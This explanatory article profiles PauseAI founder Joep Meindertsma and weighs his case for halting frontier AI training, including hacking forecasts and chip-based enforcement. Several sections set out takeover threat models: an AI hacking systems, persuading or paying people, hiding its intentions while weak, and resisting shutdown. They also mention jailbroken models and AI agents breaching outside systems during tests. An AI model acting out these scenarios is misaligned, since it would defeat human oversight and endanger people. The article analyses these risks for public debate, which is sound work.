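# Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI: background, arguments and public role

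## From civic software to the first protest, 2014 to May 2023

Joep Meindertsma is a software entrepreneur from Utrecht in the Netherlands. In May 2023 he founded PauseAI, a movement that wants governments to halt the training of more powerful general AI models until developers know how to build them safely. His proposal would keep models already in use legal and exempt smaller ones from the halt. He is a database engineer, not an AI researcher, and he matters mainly as an organiser who built street protests and lobbying around a worry that had circulated mostly among academics and programmers. PauseAI's *About Us* page now lists national chapters in a dozen countries, including Nigeria, Canada and Serbia, and names Meindertsma as chair of the board.

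### Software for citizens and councils

For almost nine years before that, he built software, much of it for local democracy. He first founded Argu, a website for political debate, in Utrecht in September 2014 with Thom van Kalkeren and Michiel van den Ingh, according to the IT History Society. Van den Ingh, who was Argu's chief executive, now sits on PauseAI's board. Slashdot's *Argu Description* sets out the site's fixed order of steps. Someone raised an issue, users drafted proposals to deal with it, some in the form of legislation, and other users added arguments for and against each proposal, which they had to support with evidence. People could reply to individual arguments and vote on the proposals, and readers could see how much support each proposal had and which parties backed it. Governments used the site to consult citizens. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Argu* (2021)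 lists a staff of seven. The code is still public, but Meindertsma writes on his GitHub profile that nobody maintains it any more.

The later products come from Ontola, the software firm he runs. OpenBesluitvorming (Dutch for "open decision-making") is a search engine for the meeting papers of Dutch municipalities and provinces. They publish their agendas, motions and attachments through several competing software systems, so a resident comparing councils' housing decisions would otherwise have to search them one at a time. The first version drew on Open Raadsinformatie ("open council information"), a joint project of Ontola, the Open State Foundation and VNG Realisatie, an arm of the association of Dutch municipalities. That project collected the records and put them into a standard form. According to Ontola's *OpenBesluitvorming Search*, the search engine then covered more than 140 local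 governments.

Ontola has since rebuilt the search engine, and the new version also replaces the older dataset. It fetches papers daily from four of the meeting systems, converts each record into a common format and links every document to the meeting it belongs to. According to Ontola's *OpenBesluitvorming*, a description from about June 2026, the search engine covers over six million documents from more than 300 organisations.

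Meindertsma first drafted Atomic Data, a standard for how programs store and exchange records, in June 2020. Ordinary users never see it. In most databases a field has a short name such as "date", which doesn't show other programs whether it means a date of birth or a date of delivery. In Atomic Data the name of every field is a web link to a definition of what the field means and what kind of value it accepts, so programs developed independently can read each other's records. The idea grew out of Argu, where Meindertsma and his colleagues had struggled with RDF, an older standard for linked data that they admired but found too difficult to use.

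He writes in the Atomic Data documentation that he is motivated by how a few large technology companies lock people's information into their own services. He would like everyone to have a private server for their own data, which could be "an old smartphone with a broken screen" next to the router. The European Union's Next Generation Internet programme took on the standard as a project, and NGI's *Atomic Data* page repeats the promise to give users the highest degree of control. Neither the standard nor its software has reached a first stable version.

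All of this work aimed to give people a say in public decisions and control over their own data. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), a podcast interview, Meindertsma said that because of his background in software engineering, he tends to focus on the danger that AI will break into computer systems. This is a narrower link between his earlier work and PauseAI than a shared aim would be.

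### The ideas behind the campaign

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program, which adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. In the spring of 2023 that was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March and which could write essays, pass university entrance exams and program. By late 2026 the term applies to GPT-4's successors instead, so the meaning of a demand to stop at the frontier depends on the year.

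An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Neither world war came close to causing either. Meindertsma uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than people at practically every task, though he grants that intelligence is not a single quantity. GPT-4 already had more knowledge than any human, but he thought it was probably still worse than people at reasoning.

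Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It is difficult because training rewards a system's behaviour, and a system may behave well in training for reasons that later lead it to behave differently. PauseAI's whole campaign depends on the idea that such a failure, a nuisance in a weak system, could be an existential risk in a superintelligence. Meindertsma was not the only person in the Netherlands with this concern. In the month Meindertsma founded PauseAI, Wim Nuijten of Eindhoven University of Technology said in the university's *No one knows for sure where we are now* that little work had gone into alignment and that he expected no solution soon, while the technology was advancing extremely fast.

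The idea of a pause was in the news before Meindertsma took it up. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited risks including machine-made propaganda, job losses and a loss of human control over civilisation. It also called for independent audits, public funding for safety research, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power.

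More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter's critics disagreed with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction by AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, thought the letter was sensationalist and distracted from the damage existing systems were already doing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

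Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that PauseAI took its name from this letter. Unlike the letter, PauseAI set no time limit on the halt, which Meindertsma wanted to last as long as it takes to make AI safe. He had little hope that companies would stop voluntarily, so he aimed at governments from the start.

### From reading to campaigning

Meindertsma's worry about AI began with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that people might then be unable to stop it. Meindertsma said on the podcast that for about seven years he found the topic abstract and very interesting. He did not expect it to matter in his lifetime and regarded it as "somebody else's problem to fix".

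That changed with the release of GPT-4, around which time he began to believe that the danger could arrive soon and could reach his family and friends. He compared the following two months to the grief that comes after a grave medical diagnosis. Meaker (2023) gives a slightly different account in the WIRED article *Safety First*, in which he had been interested for "a couple of years" and became frightened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both accounts give the same order of events and attribute his fear to the speed of progress. His own figure for the length of his interest is probably better, since he was describing his own reading and Bostrom's book had been out for nine years.

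It frustrated Meindertsma that so many people accepted the arguments for the risk and then went on as if it were not real. He came to think this was partly because they saw nothing they could do about it, and that a movement would give them something to do. But he said he started the campaign because he thought little time was left. He told Euronews in June 2023 that he saw "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within the next couple of months. Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, quotes him as saying that this was reason enough to give the policy movement everything he had. No one invented such a machine in those months, though that does not refute his view that the risk was too high to accept.

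### How far he left the software business

In describing its origins, PauseAI says that Meindertsma "put his job on hold". Khatsenkova likewise reported that he had taken a break as director of a technology company to work only on PauseAI, and quoted him on deciding to stop focusing on "my database thing", presumably Atomic Data. Yet by April 2024 the introduction to the Clearer Thinking interview described him as chief executive of Ontola and said he was working on Atomic Data, even though he had decided to devote most of his time to preventing an AI catastrophe.

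These statements are consistent when placed in date order. He took leave in the spring of 2023 but kept his ties to the firm, and within a year he was its chief executive in name and at least partly in practice. The published history of Atomic Data is weak evidence for this. It has no entries between December 2022 and September 2023, its longest gap, and then lists two new tools in the autumn. But the gap began before he took leave, and the list does not show who did the work.

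Meindertsma stepped away from his business for a time, but he now runs it alongside his campaigning. On his GitHub profile he describes himself as the chief executive of Ontola, which is developing search software that includes a new home screen for Android phones. "I like using AI, and I build AI tools," he writes there, adding that superintelligence in the near future is too dangerous to allow. In another version of the profile, he says he maintains PauseAI's website and social media channels. He also chairs PauseAI's board, whose members, according to PauseAI, are paid only their expenses. Maxime Fournes runs the international organisation as its chief executive.

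### Brussels, 23 May 2023

PauseAI held its first protest within weeks of its founding, at lunchtime on a Tuesday, outside a Microsoft office on the Rue Montoyer in Brussels. The announcement (PauseAI, 2023) demanded that governments, particularly the European Union, organise a summit on the risks of AI and pause its development until society was sufficiently prepared. Volunteers signed up on the chat service Discord, where the movement did most of its organising, and were asked to read a code of conduct first.

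PauseAI targeted Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and the AI company Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. PauseAI argued that such a race rewards companies for adding abilities and spending as little as possible on safety. Meindertsma later said the place was also chosen because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was going to speak there. The announcement quotes Altman on the dangers of AI but does not mention that he would speak, so this reason rests on Meindertsma's memory.

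According to the press release, companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. A single government would hesitate too, because no country wanted to be the first to stop. Only an agreement among many countries could overcome this reluctance, and a summit was the way to begin one.

The release's evidence for the danger consisted of quoted warnings from Altman, Musk and Gates and a claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. It compared this to boarding an aeroplane that half the engineers thought had a 10 percent chance of crashing. A placard at the protest also carried the 10 percent figure.

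Parts of the release were careless. It described the more than 27,000 people who had by then signed the March letter as mostly AI researchers and well-known technology figures, which is doubtful because anyone could sign online. It also said GPT-4 had a verbal IQ of 155. A year later, Meindertsma called placing an AI on an IQ scale "a common trap".

Meindertsma thought even a small protest could get people discussing a neglected subject, because journalists would report it and people would share the reports. So he contacted a reporter beforehand and said it would probably be the first protest in the world against AI as a threat to human existence. Politico's article appeared the day after the protest under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels". It reported five protesters, whereas Meindertsma, speaking almost a year later, remembered seven. Five is the safer number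 because the reporter was there and wrote within a day, though someone may well have come or gone during the hour and a quarter that PauseAI had set aside. Meindertsma did not complain about the headline, and he thought the article fairly described people who had no experience of protesting and had spent half an hour on the pavement explaining AI safety to a journalist.

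## The argument that AI could end humanity, 2023 to 2024, and how it has fared

Meindertsma made his fullest written case for the danger in a 2023 article for TIME, written with Otto Barten. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. The two first argue that AI could cause human extinction "if only a few conditions are met", then discuss how governments could impose a pause.

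They begin with *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord rated AI a greater risk than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. Ord's numbers, which cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, are personal judgements that justify examining the argument but can't replace it.

### From human-level AI to extinction

The first condition is human-level AI, which can do a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people can. Because AI research is one of those tasks, such an AI could build a better AI, which could do better research, and so on, with "no scientifically established limits". Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and it could end in a superintelligence.

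Much of the argument depends on this step, and Barten and Meindertsma give little support for it. The process could be slow or stop early even if nobody has established a limit. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research also takes chips and time. Two years later, Meindertsma still saw this as the point where AI becomes dangerous. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2025 interview, he described PauseAI's main goal as stopping AI before it can "meaningfully contribute to AI research". The leading laboratories have since passed that point. By late 2026 AI was writing most of their code and doing a growing share of their research, though nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

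Barten and Meindertsma next claim that people could not resist such an AI. They describe three ways it might achieve its goals. It could hack large parts of the internet and use the machines connected to it. It could tell people extremely convincing stories, helped by control of their social media feeds. Or it could earn or steal money and pay people to act for it. They expect there are many more ways, and they compare humanity's position to a chess game against the champion Magnus Carlsen, in which an ordinary player cannot predict his moves but will certainly lose.

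An AI could kill people without wanting to harm anyone. Its goal could come from a malicious person, careless instructions or a fault in training, and people could die as a side effect of its efforts to reach that goal, much as farming has wiped out animal species that farmers had nothing against. In the 2025 interview, Meindertsma borrowed Yudkowsky's example of builders who destroy an ant hill because it is in the path of a road. He also imagined an AI that takes over all the world's computers to calculate pi as effectively as possible.

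These examples assume a goal without a stopping point. An AI that calculates a million digits and then stops is no threat, and Barten and Meindertsma do not explain why a superintelligence would have an open-ended goal instead. Bostrom, whose book first interested Meindertsma in the subject, had partly answered this by arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if someone switches the AI off.

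The companies' answer to all this is alignment, which Barten and Meindertsma called a bet on an unsolved scientific problem. They pointed out that models sometimes pursue the wrong goal outside their limited training data, and that OpenAI itself called the control of a superintelligence an "open research question". Even a technical solution, they argued, would leave open whose goals the AI should pursue. Sam Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want quite different things, and a superintelligence might carry out the wishes of a few chief executives worldwide before anyone could object. People are also poor at foreseeing what their own wishes will lead to; the inventors of the steam engine, for example, did not intend to change the climate.

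Competition makes each of these problems worse. According to the article, OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, while Google rushed out its rival model, PaLM 2, without mentioning similar safety tests. People usually make technology safe by trial and error, but they might not survive an AI failure to try again.

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, put the opposite case to Meindertsma in 2024. Greenberg suspected that Altman believed the best route to safe AI was to build one version, find its faults, fix them and build the next. Meindertsma replied that commercial pressure, not caution, set the pace of releases. He added that training runs cost so much that companies have a reason to make each model far larger than the last, which makes the steps too big for this method. His reply is good if abilities jump, but if they grow smoothly, a company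 may well see early signs of trouble in a model too weak to do much damage.

### Missing evidence, institutions and chess

Theresa Züger, who heads a research group on AI and society in Berlin, objected that there was no evidence for such a danger. This was a fair description in 2023. Nobody had seen an AI improve itself beyond human control, and Barten and Meindertsma did not claim that anyone had. They did have evidence for some of the steps, such as models that pursued the wrong goal. Meindertsma later added that users had tricked virtually every released language model into breaking its makers' rules. He could also reply that anyone who waits for proof of the last step will get it too late. But that reply would defend any prediction of doom equally well, so the case has to rest on the earlier steps.

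Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford University, pointed to the institutional barriers an AI would have to get past. The three routes in the TIME article are in effect an answer to this, since an AI that can hack, persuade and pay would work through the people and machines that institutions depend on. The article contains less about how those institutions would fight back.

Corporate Crime Reporter asked Meindertsma about the journalist Karen Hao's view that human-level AI was unlikely any time soon. He answered that intelligence comes from neurons connected in a certain way, that computers can simulate neurons, and that chips are faster than brains and their size is not limited by the birth canal. He thought that disbelief might be a form of coping. His points about neurons and chips are reasons to think that human-level AI is possible, but they do not address Hao's doubt that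 it will arrive soon.

The comparison with Carlsen drew the most detailed criticism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article also appeared, a commenter called titotal wrote that people expect Carlsen to win because he has a long record of winning games that start level. There is no such record for a war between people and an AI, and the cleverer side can lose if it starts with far fewer resources. titotal had tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* by playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, against Carlsen's 2853. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish started without one rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win once. An AI that people caught early might be in a position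 like Stockfish's without a queen, facing the world's armies while it still relied on humans for electricity.

Readers replied that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak. titotal had already granted that the more intelligent side benefits from secrecy, new technology and betrayal, none of which exist in chess.

Chess programs have since undermined the experiment. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply, which is a poor way to rescue a lost position. The developers of another program, Leela, built versions for such handicaps that keep the game complicated until a human makes a mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a November 2025 match in which Leela, starting without a rook, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 long games against strong players, two of them international masters. In fast games, a person now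 needs to be close to international master strength just to break even against Leela without its queen, so titotal would almost certainly lose.

Still, some people did win in Jerusalem, all with nearly perfect play, and titotal is surely right that some handicaps are too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome. How great the handicap must be depends on how well the stronger side understands the weaker one. An AI trained on much of what people have written would have ample knowledge of them.

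### Mass hacking

In 2023 Meindertsma mainly worried that mass hacking, a threat closer to his own trade, would make society collapse. This would not require a superintelligence.

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider take control of the computer. A zero-day is a flaw of this kind that is unknown to the people who could fix it. Finding one takes rare skill, and on the podcast Meindertsma put the cost at about $100,000. He then imagined an AI that could read a program's code and find such flaws for a few cents each. Most people would use it to repair software, but programmers have to write and release a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. He thought this took a couple of weeks on average, during which the few people who want to steal or destroy could exploit the flaws. PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* adds that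 defenders have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

His example was Stuxnet, the malware that someone, probably a government, built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. He said it used seven zero-days, more than anyone had seen in a virus. The standard figure is four, the number of unpatched flaws in Microsoft's software that the security company Symantec counted in its 2011 dossier on Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, has a table of every flaw that each version exploited, whether or not it was new. It lists seven for the 2010 versions, including one that was already about two years old. His figure may come from that table, though this is a guess. The error does not affect his argument.

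He also offered the $100,000 as a rough figure. His estimate of a couple of weeks for patching looks optimistic, at least judging by Stuxnet. According to Symantec's timeline, a magazine published details of one of the four flaws, in the Windows printing software, in April 2009, and Microsoft patched it in September 2010. More recent figures also suggest that defenders often start late. The security firm VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that about 29 percent of the flaws the firm first saw attackers use in 2025 had come under attack on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6 percent a year earlier.

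It is harder to judge how bad the result would be. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, quoted in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, observed that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage. Despite that cost, the world hardly noticed. PauseAI answers that payments, transport, supply chains and power all depend on computers, so an attack that disabled most of them at once would be unlike anything so far. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that cyberattacks are usually less disastrous in themselves than nuclear war or engineered disease, but can in principle set off disasters in almost every other area.

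Even so, this falls far short of an existential risk. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns of catastrophe, but its definition of catastrophe starts at the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. For mass hacking to threaten humanity's survival, society would have to be unable to rebuild afterwards, or a superintelligence would have to be doing the hacking. Meindertsma gives no argument for the first, and the second returns to the case he made with Barten.

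### The hacking forecast in 2026

PauseAI said three things would all have to happen: an AI becomes able to find zero-days, people willing to misuse it get access to it, and they attack before defenders have patched the flaws.

The first has happened. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the World Economic Forum (2026) described as the first widely confirmed AI that finds and exploits software flaws at scale, including zero-days in major systems. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

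Anthropic tried to prevent the second by restricting the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under the name Project Glasswing. PauseAI's first choice was to forbid training such a model, but it had recommended something close to this restriction as a fallback in case someone had already trained one. The restriction covered only one company's model, however, and in 2026 Google reported the first known case of criminals using a zero-day attack created with AI.

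As for the third, repairs have been slow, as Meindertsma expected. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cited a later count by VulnCheck, in which the company's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about one in 23 of the flaws in these two groups was listed as fixed.

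Attackers have not made much use of the delay so far. Cisco Talos counted 48,196 newly recorded flaws in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Yet attackers exploited only 1.4 percent of flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). They exploited flaws found with AI no more often, using 14 out of 1,061. VulnCheck (2026) could confirm attacks on only one of the flaws from Glasswing.

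Even if the share of flaws under attack stayed at 1.4 percent, a total of 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 under attack, more than the 884 VulnCheck counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count also includes only attacks that somebody noticed. But this is a familiar kind of growth, which fits the view of Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency. She told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI was "scaling existing weaknesses" and had not created an entirely new risk.

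In October 2026 something very like Meindertsma's scenario took place. Researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and news of them got out early. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. Defenders coped at least until 26 October. By then attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

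Meindertsma was right about what AI would be able to do, but the collapse he feared has not come. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warned that AI could still shift the advantage entirely to attackers unless defenders found new ways to use it themselves. One of Meindertsma's less prominent warnings has held up better. He said in 2024 that a dangerous model poses a risk even before its release, because things can go wrong inside the laboratory, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems during tests.

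### Dangerous capabilities and the 1 percent

Hacking also best illustrates how Meindertsma thinks about intelligence. Greenberg raised the objection that superintelligence is a muddled idea, since an AI can be better than people at some things and worse at others. Meindertsma agreed, and asked listeners to picture a circular chart with a spike for each ability, so that every AI has its own shape. In his view, some possible shapes are dangerous because they combine, say, hacking with skill at manipulating people, and an AI could have such a shape while being mediocre at much else. He was especially wary of reasoning, because an AI that reasons well can acquire or invent other dangerous things.

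This is a better account of the danger than the "godlike AI" of the TIME article, and it holds up against the objection. But Meindertsma admitted that he did not know what the dangerous shapes look like, and the danger does not depend on shape alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that the same model may pose very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state that already has the equipment.

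Meindertsma wanted to treat every model above a certain size as dangerous. He argued that banning only the dangerous abilities would not work, because nobody can tell before training which abilities a model will have. Testing it afterwards helps only in part. The Centre for Future Generations compares the testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. PauseAI cites GPT-4, whose ability to hack websites without human help was discovered 18 months after its training ended. Users can also give a finished model new tools, which add abilities that tests of the original model would not find.

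This led to his argument for pausing at once. He accepted that a pause could come too early and deprive the world of useful inventions. But since no one could say which training run would produce a dangerous AI, society had to decide how much risk to take, and he thought the chance that the next run would produce one was already above 1 percent. He did not derive this number. Barten and Meindertsma had quoted a similar one from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who said he had met nobody in an AI laboratory who put the risk from a next-generation model below 1 percent. But Tallinn was talking about the risk of "blowing up the planet", a much worse outcome than creating a dangerous AI.

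One reason to stop for a 1 percent risk is that a risk that seems tolerable in one training run is much less tolerable over many. As an illustration, which is not Meindertsma's own, suppose that each run independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI. The chance of at least one such result in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for ten runs and 18.2 percent for twenty.

The assumption that runs are independent is convenient but probably false. Developers use similar methods from one run to the next, so a string of harmless results is some evidence that the method is harmless. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that current methods can never produce a dangerous AI, and a 10 percent chance that they do so in one run out of ten. The first run still carries a 1 percent risk, but the total over twenty runs is only 8.8 percent. On the other hand, each new model tends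 to be more capable than the last. If the risk per run starts at 1 percent and doubles each time, the total reaches 28 percent after five runs.

Developers have trained many stronger models since Meindertsma gave his 1 percent figure in April 2024, and none has caused a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against him, because even if every run carried a 1 percent risk, twenty independent runs would all be harmless about 82 percent of the time. The meaning of "dangerous" is a greater problem for his estimate. If the word covers an AI that finds zero-days at scale, his main example, then a training run produced one within two years, and society has continued to function. Turning his 1 percent into a risk of extinction would also require the chance that a dangerous AI leads to disaster, and he gave no figure for that.

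## The case that a pause can be enforced, 2023 to 2024, and how it has fared

In a 2023 article for TIME, Barten and Meindertsma asked governments to ban the training of any AI model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. PauseAI (2024) later proposed forbidding the training of any general model that had more than 10¹² parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 itself probably took about 2×10²⁵ operations, so this rule would have let OpenAI keep selling it but not train it again.

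### "Provably safe"

Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that the pause should last until developers can build AI that is "provably safe". He meant a mathematical guarantee that an AI will not escape human control or help someone do great harm, for instance by creating a biological weapon.

Greenberg objected that an AI that can debug a program can also find security flaws in it, and cannot determine whether the person asking wrote the program or wants to attack it. A guarantee against misuse would seem to rule out debugging altogether. Meindertsma agreed. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe AI, and he said of the standard, "I don't even know exactly how to define it". Greenberg added that a flashlight is not provably safe either, since someone could kill with it. Meindertsma suggested that perhaps an AI need only be unable to escape human control, and he left the details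 to mathematicians and safety researchers. He also wanted agreement, before training resumed, on who would own and control such an AI.

This is a large concession, because his pause has no other end date. He replied that people can lift a pause whenever they choose but could not undo a superintelligence. That is a good reason to stop when in doubt, but only if people can in fact restart.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end. He thought developers might not meet a demand for proof of safety for decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. Temporary bans can also become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out, although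 biologists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes stating clearly that development should resume when provably safe AI becomes possible. This doesn't help much if Meindertsma cannot define "provably safe AI". PauseAI also accepts in its proposal that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the ban should never end.

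Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, gives a better reply in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She considers the risk of a very long halt low, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology that good. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Three weeks later, wolajacy disagreed in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), arguing that progress depends on the momentum of investment, that investors scare easily, and that restarting would be difficult once they had left.

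But wolajacy's argument explains a slow restart better than a permanent halt. Barnett's example of American nuclear power is harder for Grace to answer. Building reactors in the United States stayed legal and nobody forgot how useful they were, yet capacity has hardly grown since 1990. But other power stations could do the work of reactors, and a superintelligence would have no such substitute. A halt lasting decades therefore seems quite possible, and a permanent one much less so.

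### What researchers would do with the time

Meindertsma wanted a pause mainly to give safety researchers more time to work. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought the extra time would help them little. She argued that alignment research advances by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, which would be hard for researchers limited to GPT-4 or weaker models. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thought their theories from that period were mostly useless or misleading.

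PauseAI would let regulators approve particular larger training runs if they could be sure the runs were safe, but researchers may need to do a run to find out whether it is safe. Time has weakened Belrose's objection more than this exemption does, because existing models would stay legal, and a pause in late 2026 would therefore leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4.

Many governments preferred to let companies train any model they liked and test it before release. Meindertsma welcomed such tests, including those he understood President Biden's 2023 executive order to require, but thought they came too late, since a dangerous model is a risk even before release. Someone might steal it from the company's servers, for instance, and the parameters of Meta's Llama model had already leaked.

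### Controlling the chips

Greenberg also raised the objection that if careful developers pause, reckless ones will overtake them. Meindertsma called this "definitely a risk" and said that fines would not be enough and that governments had to make it physically hard to train a large model. This approach, called compute governance, regulates AI by tracking and limiting access to the chips needed to train it.

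A pause might be enforceable because so few companies can make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says other countries would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Large training runs are also hard to hide. GPT-4 needed 25,000 Nvidia chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million in total, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*.

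Governments would first record where the chips are. They could then require new built-in software that stops a chip after a certain amount of work unless its owner has a licence. Chips could also answer signals from trusted servers, and the delay would show their location to within tens of kilometres. Inspectors could use satellite heat images, electricity records and tips from employees to find secret data centres. PauseAI admits that owners could tamper with the software and that an underground site is harder to see.

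Nvidia is the weakest of the three control points, since Google trains models on chips of its own design. ASML is the strongest, and PauseAI points out that its machines already have remote shutdown switches, so that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". But the switches would only stop factories from making new chips, and data centres could keep training models on the chips they already had. In December 2025 PauseAI demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, but this measure would have the same limit.

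### From two national bans to a treaty

Barten and Meindertsma wanted the United States and Britain to act first, because the leading laboratories were there and a national ban needs no negotiation. A treaty would follow, perhaps at the British summit in the autumn of 2023, and they advised against excluding China. The summit produced no treaty, and PauseAI (2025) concedes that none of the first three summits produced anything legally binding.

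PauseAI's pages are inconsistent about how much a national ban would achieve. The unsigned *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to pause the most advanced models, because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". *Building the Pause Button* says the organisation does not expect any single country to manage a pause, and the 2025 proposal calls both the United States and China crucial.

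By late 2026 the feasibility page was out of date. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. In early December the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, they would take the lead within months of an American ban.

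Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an American official called this practice the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An American pause would deprive Chinese developers of newer models to learn from, which would probably slow them down without stopping them.

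Belrose also expected that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for laboratories abroad, and illegal laboratories at home would rent foreign computers. PauseAI's answer is a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, "in extreme cases", military intervention, so a pause enforced this way also carries a risk of war.

Under the treaty, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve model releases and new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had 1.5 billion, so licensing would cover far more than the few models at the frontier. The 2025 version adds that no single country should be able to veto the treaty. But if the United States and China are both crucial, each has a veto in practice, and PauseAI does not explain how to get around this.

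Meindertsma saw merit in a stronger version, proposed by the advocacy group ControlAI, in which only one international organisation would be allowed to develop more capable models. He thought it much safer than a race between companies, though he understood why people fear so much power in one place.

### Why the cap has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a training run that takes *C* operations today can be matched with *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table gives illustrative figures for a run of 2×10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's.

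| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁴ | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 7×10²⁴ | 2×10²⁴ | 2.5×10²³ |
| 6 times | 3×10²⁴ | 6×10²³ | 1.5×10²² |

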